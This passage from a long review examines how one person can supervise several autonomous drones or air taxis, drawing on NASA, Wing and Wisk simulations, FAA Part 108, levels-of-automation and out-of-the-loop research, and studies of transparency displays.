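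Pilots took longer when two conflicts happened at once. They dealt with the drone on screen after about 17 seconds and the other after 28 to 30, around the time the caution became a warning. Monk and colleagues report that some pilots didn't know about the second conflict until the warning sounded. If a third conflict added about 12 more seconds, the pilot would reach it with about 13 seconds left. The number of simultaneous conflicts may therefore matter more than the number of aircraft, though a larger fleet is more likely to have several at once.

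Pilots did much worse on tasks without an alert. No sound played when a conflict ended, so a drone stayed off its route until the pilot remembered it or noticed that the traffic information had disappeared. There was also no alarm when a drone had circled for long enough, and with five drones, pilots let them circle an average of more than three and a half minutes too long.

*Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, gives the figures for status questions. While the pilots worked, the researchers sent them chat messages asking about the current status of the aircraft. Pilots took nearly twice as long to reply with five drones as with one, which suggests that they were less aware of each drone's status. However, the data came from only ten pilots, and a slow reply may just mean that the pilot was busy.

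These results give some support to both positions. In almost every conflict, the alerts directed pilots to the right aircraft in time, even when the pilots were viewing a different aircraft. But the pilots neglected tasks that had no alert. Designers could fix these particular lapses with a "clear of conflict" tone and an alarm on the timer. But they can't write an alert for a problem they haven't foreseen, and even a foreseeable mistake can be missed, as happened when someone put the centre of the Orlando drone show in the wrong place.

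The low failure rate calls for some caution. Rorie and colleagues excluded a sixteenth pilot as an extreme outlier, with slow responses and a high rate of conflicts in which a drone came too close. This may be reasonable when comparing averages, but a safety case has to cover the slowest supervisor on the roster. There were also too few failures to show whether five drones are riskier than one. Even zero failures in 86 conflicts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

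The pilots themselves said that three drones was about the most they could comfortably manage. One called five "definitely the workload max".

Two conflicts at once were also the hardest case in a wildfire simulation run by Julie Adams, who led the Wing study. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes how certified pilots supervised four large autonomous aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant. The pilots worked from an airport with no control tower and followed radio instructions from an "air boss", who coordinated the uncrewed aircraft fighting the fire. They successfully supervised all four, even in complex situations, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant locations.

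The article gives no scores or number of participants, so we can't tell how large the drop was. It seems plausible that two distant intruders are harder to handle because the pilot has to watch separate parts of the map while answering the radio. In the Wing study, by contrast, two crewed aircraft did not raise the workload of the pilots, who didn't have to steer anything. But the pilots' awareness fell during those encounters, according to the m:N Working Group's summary of Adams's talk.

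These results fit the view of Samantha Emerson, who leads the working group's NASA contract at the research company Aptima. She told DRONELIFE (2026) that the safe limit depends on the number of aircraft, the density and activity of other air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. Four aircraft that may need little attention in empty sky could each need a separate decision within a minute near a busy airport.

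### The Wisk and NASA simulation

In July 2026, the air-taxi developer Wisk (2026) announced that a simulation with NASA had provided evidence that one supervisor could manage three aircraft. Wisk's supervisors worked with air traffic controllers at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated taxis followed set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart, among conventional air traffic. The scenarios covered normal flights and emergencies, sometimes with more than one emergency at a time.

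The test was relevant to the dispute, and the teams collected the right kinds of data: communication response times, delays in completing tasks, situational awareness and workload. But the announcement omits the results, the number of supervisors who took part, and how they coped when emergencies overlapped.

Brinkmann, who covered the simulation for Aerospace America, reports that it lasted four days and that Wisk declined to say how many flights it simulated at once or per day. According to Wisk, NASA also evaluated the findings. But neither account quotes anyone from NASA or cites a NASA report, so the claim of success comes only from Wisk. Wisk has a commercial interest in the result, and one of its managers told Brinkmann that not needing a pilot for each aircraft lowers operating costs.

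The claim is plausible, because three is below the limit of four that NASA's earlier tests suggested, and the set routes would have made each taxi's next move easier to predict. Because the routes were set, though, the simulation may be a poor guide to taxis that choose their own way round a storm. To judge the claim, outsiders would need each supervisor's scores, especially from the sessions with overlapping emergencies.

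Wisk also called this the first such study in controlled airspace. That may be true for air taxis, but the pilots in NASA's Reaper experiment also flew in simulated controlled airspace and coordinated with a controller. Each pilot had five aircraft in one of their sessions.

### What civil rules require

Civil regulators have not agreed on a standard number of aircraft per person. At the July 2025 panel, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol said that European rules still require a pilot or operator in command who is responsible for the flight. The number of aircraft allowed per person depends on the operator's certificate and on a risk assessment, and the operator must convince the regulator that the operation is safe. The limit accounts for the expected workload, including when things go wrong. Hately said that four aircraft per person was typical and that some operators had reached ten on flights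 beyond visual line of sight. New Zealand's maximum for agricultural spraying was three.

These ratios vary so much partly because they can leave out other people who are watching. Hately described an approved light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, but they also had four observers and a project manager.

In the United States, companies have had to seek exceptions to rules that were not written for one person supervising several drones. Tim Beglau of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the panel that operators of drones under 55 pounds could apply for a waiver, while operators of larger ones needed an exemption under the rules for commercial air carriers. Seven companies were making deliveries under those carrier rules.

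The FAA (2025) has proposed replacing many of these exceptions with a new set of rules called Part 108, which it published for comment on 7 August 2025. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet for delivery, farming, surveying and similar work. It is therefore relevant to Wing and Zipline, but not to air taxis.

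Part 108 would divide the supervisor's job between two roles. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, an "operations supervisor" would be responsible for overall safety, security and compliance, while "flight coordinators" would directly oversee the aircraft as needed. The air-taxi supervisor's job resembles the flight coordinator's, not the operations supervisor's. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2025), says that people in both roles would oversee each operation and that neither role would require an FAA pilot certificate.

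The thinking behind the proposal is close to the fleet-plus-alerts view. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot's role will continue to shrink as autonomy increases, and that the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention for safety. DroneXL itself says the supervisor's job would be "simply to make sure that the automation is doing its job".

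Record-keeping, however, would cover every aircraft. Crowell & Moring says operators would have to record each flight's time, purpose, path and personnel, among other things. A company could therefore reconstruct what a particular drone did, even if nobody was following it at the time.

Beglau told the panel that the FAA had reviewed research on how people and systems handle emergencies, and on how much a person must monitor each aircraft. The agency turned this into a checklist to guide operators under Part 108. That suggests it thought the amount of individual monitoring needed could vary between operations.

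The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This might reduce a drone's legal duty to give way, but the supervisor would still need to know about a conflict, because the other pilot might not have seen the drone.

As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not issued the final rule. AVweb reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. In July, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the version already public was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

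### Handing over a faulty aircraft

A supervisor who normally watches the fleet as a whole needs a way to give a faulty aircraft full attention. NASA studies this at Langley Research Center's Remote Operations for Autonomous Missions (ROAM) centre, where operators fly small drones beyond visual line of sight. Politowicz said in his July 2025 talk that Langley's procedure for handing over "unhealthy" aircraft takes into account how long the necessary tasks take and whether they need sustained attention. In the taxi example, a supervisor might keep an aircraft that needs only one command but hand over one that needs twenty minutes of troubleshooting.

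The colleague who takes the taxi with the hot motor needs to know its temperature, its remaining battery, its landing pad and any commands it has already received. A supervisor who hasn't followed the taxi can't explain much of this, so the display has to provide it. The colleague also needs to know that another taxi has turned left and will pass close to the same pad. One person was responsible for both aircraft before the handover and had a chance of spotting this problem, but afterwards each supervisor has information about only one of the aircraft unless they talk to each other or share a display.

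The first supervisor could instead keep the faulty taxi and hand over the three healthy ones. The person who knows most about the fault would then stay in charge of it, but the colleague's fleet would suddenly grow by three. The swarm experiment gives a slight reason to worry about sudden increases, although viewers had little trouble with small ones. An experiment could compare the two kinds of handover.

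Extra people help only if everyone knows who is doing what. Hately told the panel that in some operations, going from one operator to two had caused confusion when their roles were less clearly defined. A team has to settle in advance who accepts an aircraft and when control transfers, because otherwise each supervisor may think the other is controlling it.

Few spare people may be needed if serious faults are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten supervisors have four taxis each, each taxi has one serious fault per 100 flying hours, and each fault takes one person 20 minutes to handle. On average, 0.13 faults would be in progress at any moment. If faults occur independently, two or more would overlap less than 1% of the time, so one spare person would usually be enough.

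But faults and handovers can come in clusters. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* says that operators may also need to hand over aircraft during take-off or landing, or when traffic density changes. A storm over the city could affect all ten supervisors at once, leaving none of them time to take on another taxi.

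### Tests that would settle the point

A better experiment would ask about individual aircraft and then test whether knowing about them makes a difference. The researchers would freeze a simulation at an unpredictable moment, choose an aircraft at random, and ask where it is, why it is behaving as it is, and what it will do next. Because the choice is random, the supervisor couldn't prepare by watching only the aircraft most likely to come up. The average score would estimate the share of the fleet the supervisor knows about. Someone who can answer for only 4 of 20 aircraft would get about 20% right, plus any correct guesses.

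Later in the session, one aircraft would fail unexpectedly. The NASA pilots had practised resolving conflicts before each session, and later participants in the Wing study knew when to expect a new weather report, so neither experiment shows how people respond to a complete surprise. The researchers would record how long the supervisor took to notice the failure and to send a correct command, and whether every aircraft stayed safe. In some sessions an alert would sound, while in others the only sign would be the aircraft's behaviour.

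The researchers could choose at random whether the failure affects an aircraft the supervisor has just checked or one they haven't looked at for ten minutes. Comparing supervisors who scored well on the questions with those who scored badly would be less reliable, because the first group might be better at the whole job. If supervisors recovered the recently checked aircraft faster or more safely even when an alert sounded, that would support following each aircraft. If the alert removed the difference, fleet awareness would be enough for failures of that kind. The sessions without an alert would show how much depends on the alert working.

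Such an experiment would need many people, because a failure can completely surprise each supervisor only once. The researchers would need about 75 supervisors in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 95% recovery rate from an 80% rate. The Wing study and FleetScape each had six supervisors. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different fleet sizes and kinds of aircraft, since a supervisor has less time to respond when an air taxi's motor is failing than when a parcel drone can land in a field.

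## Whether handing over more decisions weakens the ability to step in

Because the air taxi chose its own route around the storm, the supervisor could keep working on the hot motor. Choosing the route by hand would have taken attention away from the faulty aircraft, but it would also have made the supervisor check the storm, the battery and the traffic near the landing pad. Automation therefore gives people time to look around, but it also takes away the decisions that make them look and keep their mental models up to date. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, especially when the software makes a bad decision and the supervisor has to step in.

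### How supervisors fall out of the loop

People who have been watching automation tend to notice problems later and take over more slowly than people who have been doing the task, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, is mainly about industrial process plants but also draws on aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts from the observation that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes the emergencies.

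Supervisors struggle to keep checking decisions they have handed over. According to vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Supervisors also have little reason to check how software is handling a storm if it has handled the last fifty correctly. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

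The supervisor then understands the situation less well. Bainbridge says that operators who control a process themselves remember the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. A supervisor who had sent the taxi round the storm would know why it went left and that it would land with less battery, while one who only watched might have seen the same map without working that out. This knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

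Automation may hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of an air taxi's motors weakens, the flight software might give the others more power, and the taxi would fly normally until it had no power in reserve. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

When the supervisor finally notices a fault, they have to diagnose it with an incomplete picture of the situation and respond with skills they rarely use. In a process plant, those include manual control, but supervisors of autonomous aircraft don't fly by hand. They are more likely to lose skill at replanning, such as choosing a new pad or deciding which aircraft lands first. Someone whose software has replanned every flight for a year may have done it themselves only in training. They now have to do it when something has already gone wrong, which is when, Bainbridge argues, they need to be more skilled and less busy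 than usual.

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this account in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. After the system failed, people with low situational awareness took longer to make decisions. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Showing a passive supervisor the same data may therefore not be enough to maintain awareness.

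The harm also depends on how much time the supervisor has. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, as it may be for a parcel drone but not for an air taxi. If a taxi must respond within a few seconds, only software is fast enough. If there is a little more time, a supervisor could gain more with a well-practised response, such as holding all the other taxis away from the pad.

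Bainbridge suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift to keep their skills fresh, or practice in a simulator if that is unrealistic. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice at work.

### One decision at several levels of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels matter most here, and the table applies them to an air taxi whose landing pad has just closed while the supervisor spends two minutes on another aircraft.

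| Level | What the software does | What happens during those two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4: suggests | Proposes another pad, which the supervisor has to enter | The taxi keeps flying towards the closed pad |
| 5: acts after approval | Proposes another pad and diverts when the supervisor agrees | The taxi keeps flying towards the closed pad |
| 6: acts unless the supervisor vetoes it | Announces the diversion and waits, say, 30 seconds | The taxi diverts after 30 seconds without a check |
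| 7: acts and reports | Diverts the taxi, then tells the supervisor | The taxi diverts immediately, and the report waits |

Engineers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". If the supervisor is too busy to answer, a level 5 system waits, and a good plan may come too late, while a level 6 system proceeds, and a bad plan may go ahead.

Consent also becomes impractical as the fleet grows. If each aircraft needs three changes of plan an hour and each check takes 15 seconds (both figures are invented), a supervisor with four aircraft spends 3 minutes an hour approving changes. With 76 aircraft, approvals take 57 minutes of every hour. A supervisor of a large fleet would have to let the software make most of these decisions, or approve them without checking them properly.

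Even with time to check, the supervisor may not be able to tell whether the software is right. Bainbridge points out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. For the diverted taxi, the supervisor might check that the new pad is open and within range, without knowing whether it is the best choice.

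One aircraft can also operate at several levels of automation at once. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe three nested loops: keeping the aircraft flying, navigating, and managing the mission. They argue that the first must be fully automatic if one person is to control several aircraft. The dispute is therefore about navigation and mission management.

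*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents the argument that intermediate levels of automation keep the operator involved, and so improve awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. But an operator can repeatedly press "approve" without being involved in the decisions.

### Four drones and four decision aids

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with twelve people and four simulated combat drones, whose waiting times suggested a limit on fleet size, also compared levels of automation. The drones' flight control and navigation stayed the same for everyone. Only the aid for managing the mission changed:

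- a table of times and the next expected action (roughly level 1)
- the same information on a colour-coded timeline (level 2)
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes (level 4)
- the timeline with software that armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it (level 6)

The group with the veto system scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to the group having less to do and so more time to watch. But the group did no better on questions about what would happen next. This is roughly what one would expect if automation gives people more time to watch without improving their ability to predict. The evidence is weak, though, because each group had three people and the difference in scores on the questions about the current situation was only marginally significant (p = 0.084).

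The experiment also tested whether people would stop a wrong action. Commanders sometimes removed a target from the mission by chat message, and the participant then had to make sure no drone attacked it. Participants destroyed one such target in the session with seven unplanned events and seven such targets in the session with thirteen events.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the experiment, that the veto system performed best on several measures but had more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Cummings and Mitchell's paper found no statistically significant difference between the four groups in wrongly destroyed targets. Eight errors among twelve people are too few to show which aid was safest.

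Cummings and Mitchell suggest that automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence that the computer is wrong, may explain the errors with the veto system. This is plausible, but people with the simplest aid also made more of these errors than the two groups in between, and they can't have been leaving the decision to the software because they had to fire the weapons themselves. They may have been too busy to act on the message, while the people with the veto system had time but didn't check.

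The level 4 aid produced the worst performance in the busier session because people fixated on the future schedule, which gave them more work. The case for intermediate levels would have favoured this aid. Cummings and Mitchell also cite two studies by Ruff and colleagues of people who controlled up to four drones. In the first, management by consent gave the best awareness and performance, but in the second, results did not differ between levels. The details of an aid may matter as much as its level.

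Some participants in the busier session became too overloaded to manage all four drones. One focused on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for almost five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following the plan, and missed six targets. A supervisor who has to step in may therefore do better by leaving some aircraft to the software for a while, if it can handle them.

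In 2008, Manzey and colleagues tested takeover more directly. Their participants used an automated aid to find and manage faults while doing other tasks, according to *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010). The aid improved performance on both the faults and the other tasks, but it was occasionally wrong, and about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had used the highest level of automation also did worse when they went back to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

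### Automation that comes and goes

Adaptive automation adjusts the software's share of the work while a task is under way. It can take over work when a person is overloaded and hand some back when the workload falls. Its supporters hope this will free the person's attention in busy periods and keep them practised in quiet ones.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested the first half of this idea. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the drone, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map for symbols that moved.

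Each person did twelve missions, four under each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified all the targets themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements on the map.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
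|---|---|---|---|
| Map movements noticed after halfway | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions correct after halfway | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

When people no longer had to identify targets, they noticed about twice as many changes elsewhere, which is good evidence that automation can free attention. The awareness scores are harder to interpret. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have got about 50% right, but people in the manual condition scored only 30%. Presumably they were too busy to answer many of the questions. Some of the improvement with automation may therefore reflect more time to answer rather than better awareness.

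The advantage of adaptive over static automation is puzzling. The software stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition, yet they noticed more movements. Parasuraman and colleagues got the same statistical results when they left out the people whose software had stayed off. The timing of the help therefore can't explain the difference, which may have been due to chance or something else about the conditions.

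The software also stayed on until the end of each mission, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people have to take the work back. An earlier experiment, which Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1996, came closer to testing this. According to Chen and colleagues, it lasted 90 minutes, and people in the adaptive conditions got manual control back for a while in the middle. Just afterwards, they monitored their instruments significantly better than people whose automation had stayed on throughout. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short hands-on period in each shift, at least for monitoring.

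An adaptive system also needs a good trigger for shifting work between the software and the person. Engineers have tried mission events, the person's performance, and physical signals such as brain activity. A trigger based on workload would miss a supervisor who is calm but unaware of what is happening. The 2009 experiment's trigger was better suited to that problem because it measured whether people were noticing changes. For the air-taxi supervisor, though, handing work back is risky whenever a fault might be developing. The software would have to recognise those moments, and the supervisor may be needed most when the software cannot recognise them.

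### What experienced operators did with more help

Most participants in these experiments were not experienced at operating several drones at once. In a series of simulator studies with military drone operators, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, 2016) gradually added tools to find out how many aircraft one person could handle.

In the first study, five operators with four to seven years of experience monitored the health of the aircraft, such as the state of the engine and communications. At first they compared the numbers for five aircraft with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per aircraft. The researchers then added indicators that showed when a value was abnormal and displayed all the aircraft at once. Checking an aircraft then took two minutes, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft.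 With further changes to the display, they managed 15 to 17 aircraft.

Finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average with the paper checklist, and the indicators did not shorten that time. Operators found the cause in under five minutes in 95% of cases only when they could see a graph of how each value had changed. But studying the graphs took attention, and operators who used them could supervise only about ten aircraft.

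Software can therefore help a supervisor detect a fault sooner without helping them diagnose it faster. An alarm would alert the taxi supervisor to a hot motor, but someone who had been watching that motor would also know whether its temperature had risen suddenly or gradually. The graphs showed operators some of that history even if they hadn't been following every aircraft. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the same five people tested each version, at least a month apart.

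Operators could handle far fewer aircraft when they also had to manage the mission and aim the cameras. In the second study, ten operators used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control no more than three.

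Single operators then received tools that could move a camera through a list of points or make one drone follow another. With two drones, an operator using the tools settled into the task in 2 minutes instead of 6 and still missed only about 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building. Handing over this routine work evidently helped, but the comparison did not test how well operators would manage if the tools suddenly stopped working.

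Adding people didn't always improve awareness. With three drones, a team of three missed 1% of the vehicles entering or leaving, while one operator with the tools missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle in, compared with 3.5 for the single operator. Porat and colleagues say the team members were not fully aware of what the others were doing.

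### Managing aircraft in teams

Another way to hand over decisions is to give orders to a group of aircraft and let the software divide up the work. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) asked five aerospace students to search for wildfires in a 30-minute mission that started with three drones and had more than six in its later parts. The students could control each drone separately or assign it to a team with its own search area. For teams, the software helped plan routes and allocate drones.

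Planke and colleagues say the mission's complexity seemed to grow exponentially with the number of drones, mainly because of interactions between them. If only interactions between pairs matter, the growth is slower but still steep. Three drones make 3 pairs, six make 15 and nine make 36. If nine drones are grouped into three teams, the supervisor has only 3 pairs of teams to think about, as long as the software keeps drones in the same team from interfering with one another.

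The students tended to control drones individually at first and switch to teams as the fleet grew. Planke and colleagues observed that the students kept better awareness when they managed teams. But the study did not compare the two methods experimentally, and students who coped well may have been more willing to use teams. Average self-rated awareness fell from 9.6 in the first ten minutes to 6.2 and then 4.0, so teams did not offset the effect of having more drones.

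Some students never switched, saying the automation was not transparent or reliable enough. Others trusted it too much. Students sometimes failed to take direct control of a drone that needed help because they were busy, overwhelmed, or assumed the software would fix the problem. The last case is a small example of the out-of-the-loop problem, since the student could have stepped in but didn't know it was necessary.

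Team control makes this mistake easier to make. If a supervisor tells three taxis to clear an area and two of them leave, the group may appear to be following the order. A supervisor who had ordered each taxi out separately would be more likely to notice that the third had stayed. A team display therefore needs to show which member isn't following the order, as well as the team's overall progress.

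### Does the trade-off hold in complex work?

Onnasch and colleagues looked for the trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took on more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm seemed most likely once the software began choosing actions as well as analysing information. For the taxi supervisor, that would be the step from software that shows which pads are open to software that picks one.

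Jamieson and Skraaning use realistic simulators to study how people work with automation in complex process control. They did not find the trade-off there. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they also say that human-factors models were of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of such studies. They support that claim with their own work, which was then in preparation.

Both findings could be right for the tasks they cover. In a simple laboratory experiment, the automated task may be most of the job, so a person who no longer does it has little reason to look at the display. A plant operator has many related tasks, and doing one by hand can reveal something about an automated one. An air-taxi supervisor who still arranges the order of landings will notice a diverted taxi, even if the software chose the diversion.

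Experience could also hide the problem. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Experts who learned the work manually may still be able to take over competently after years of automation. A new air-taxi supervisor might never have replanned a busy fleet without software, so good results with experts would not show that newcomers could do it. Experts are also hard to recruit, which can keep studies small, and small studies can easily miss a real effect.

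The type of job probably matters too. Wing's pilots make few decisions about individual drones, so their work is closer to the simple monitoring tasks in which researchers have found the trade-off. A fighter pilot directing Collaborative Combat Aircraft has many other reasons to follow the battle, and so may stay more aware of the situation but have less time to correct a drone.

Recent experiments with larger fleets don't settle whether handing over more decisions weakens the ability to step in. In the 2026 FleetScape study, as their fleets grew, six pilots relied more on autonomy and became less aware of the drones. But the study varied the number of drones, not the level of automation. The pilots might have known even less about 15 drones if they had tried to control each one by hand.

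### A failure late in a long shift

Short experiments are a poor test of a problem that develops slowly. Parasuraman and colleagues' missions lasted five minutes, and Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted thirty. Bainbridge estimates that people can watch an uneventful display for about half an hour, so even the longer sessions ended around when the worst of the problem might start. The participants were also busy, unlike a supervisor late in a quiet shift.

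A better experiment would randomly assign each supervisor to one level of automation, from software that only suggests changes of plan to software that makes them and then reports them. Supervisors would work several four-hour shifts in which the software handled every change correctly until near the end of the last shift, when it would send an air taxi to a closed pad. Other supervisors at each level would face the same error twenty minutes into their first shift. If the late error was harder to catch than the early one only at the higher levels of automation, that would be strong evidence that handing over decisions had weakened the supervisors' ability to step in.

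The main measure should be whether the taxi reached a safe pad in time. Reaction time alone would be misleading, because a supervisor at level 5 can stop the error by refusing approval, while one at level 7 has to notice and undo it. The researchers should also record whether people understood what had gone wrong, since someone might choose a safe pad by luck.

For another group, the software should stop replanning altogether. This would test whether supervisors can still do the work themselves, whereas a wrong diversion mainly tests whether they are checking. Some supervisors should also replan by hand for ten minutes in the middle of each shift, to test whether the benefit for monitoring found in the 1996 experiment extends to taking over.

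As in the proposed test of whether supervisors must follow each aircraft, every group would need about 75 supervisors. Testing four levels with early and late errors would therefore take 600, not counting the groups that lose the planner or practise by hand. A more realistic first study would compare only approval and veto, with late errors, and would take 150.

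## Whether showing plans and reasons restores prediction

When software chooses an air taxi's route round a storm, a display could give the supervisor some of what they would have known from planning the route by hand. If the map had shown the taxi's new route with the note "avoiding storm, passing the landing pad in 90 seconds", the supervisor could have looked up from the hot motor and known immediately where the taxi was going and why.

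Transparency is how far a system shows its current action, its reasons, its expected outcome and its uncertainty. Supporters argue that an autonomous aircraft is hard to predict only while its plan is hidden. The software has already worked out where the aircraft will go next, so the supervisor can read the plan instead of guessing. With a good display, the aircraft might even be easier to predict than a human pilot, whose intentions don't appear on any screen.

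Critics doubt that one person can read the plans of many aircraft, or that a plan will still hold by the time it matters. They also worry that people will stop questioning a plan if it comes with a good reason.

### One drone leaves its search area

The best-known guide to what a display should show is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It adapts the three levels of Endsley's model of awareness, which describe what a person knows, to describe what the display should provide.

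Suppose five drones are searching a forest for a missing hiker, and drone 3 suddenly leaves its area to recharge. The messages in this table are invented.

| Level | What the display should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone's state, goal and proposed action | "Returning to base to recharge, then resuming search" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it has to work within | "Headwind draining battery. 30% left, 22% needed to get home" |
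| 3 | The expected result, with its uncertainty | "Back in 20 to 30 minutes. North corner unsearched until then" |

Without these messages, the supervisor might think that drone 3 had a fault, or that it had found the hiker and was following them. The Level 1 message rules out both and gives the drone's next action. Level 2 helps with the other drones, because drone 4 is flying in the same wind and will probably have to leave soon too. Level 3 helps the supervisor decide whether to send another drone to the north corner.

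Chen and colleagues say that a supervisor may not always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. They also expect more information to take more work to read, although software can offset some of this by calculating figures such as the drone's return time. They do not expect transparency always to increase trust, because people should trust software less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

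### Accepting good advice

A display that shows the software's plans and reasons could help the supervisor in three ways. They might make better use of the software's advice, such as a suggestion to send drone 5 to the north corner. They might know more about what the drones are doing now, such as where drone 3 is going and why. Or they might predict better what the drones will do next, such as drone 4 leaving in the next few minutes. Studies often treat all three as evidence that transparency works, but a supervisor can agree to send drone 5 without knowing what drone 4 is about to do.

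The strongest evidence is about software that advises the operator. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants gave orders to several uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant used the agent at three levels of transparency.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency, selected from 1,714 search results. In six of them, people judged the software's proposals, for example on how to defend a base with air, land and sea vehicles. In three of the six, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when the display showed more information. None of the six found a change in workload.

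More recent results are less encouraging for wrong proposals. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. Software recommended one and was wrong on 20% of missions. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display added graphs of the software's calculation, including the factors it included, such as rain. If the software had left rain out, the graph had no rain symbol, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

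In the first experiment, with 73 students, people accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. They rejected wrong recommendations slightly less often with the fuller display, but the difference was not significant. In the second experiment, with 88 students, people again accepted more correct recommendations with the fuller display, with no significant difference in correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments on the same task. Overall, the fuller display helped people accept good advice, decide faster and feel less workload. It did not help them reject bad advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software in general.

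If 80 of 100 recommendations are correct, raising the acceptance rate for correct ones from 88% to 92% means that people accept about three more good plans. This is useful when the system needs a person's approval before it acts. But an air taxi that diverts by itself and reports afterwards doesn't need approval. Its supervisor is there mainly to catch bad plans, and the pooled results showed no improvement in that.

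The students also judged one recommendation at a time, and in the second experiment they had up to 30 seconds for each. The results therefore can't show how well people use the same graphs when several aircraft change their plans at once.

### Knowing the present state

Nine of the 17 studies in the review measured situational awareness. Some found an improvement, some found no effect, and some found both, depending on the display or the test. In the work closest to the supervisor's job, participants monitored drones, steered them away from hazards and searched for items of interest. Their awareness improved and their workload fell when the display showed changes to a drone's flight path, including its past, present or projected path.

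Adding more information didn't always help. In one experiment, a ground robot reported what it saw and which way it was turning. People's awareness was no better when the robot added that it was turning to avoid a collision, presumably because they could work that out themselves.

Studies may disagree partly because they measured awareness differently. In one experiment on helicopter crews working with drones, awareness improved on a freeze-probe test but not in self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues also advise caution because the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and 12 of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts.

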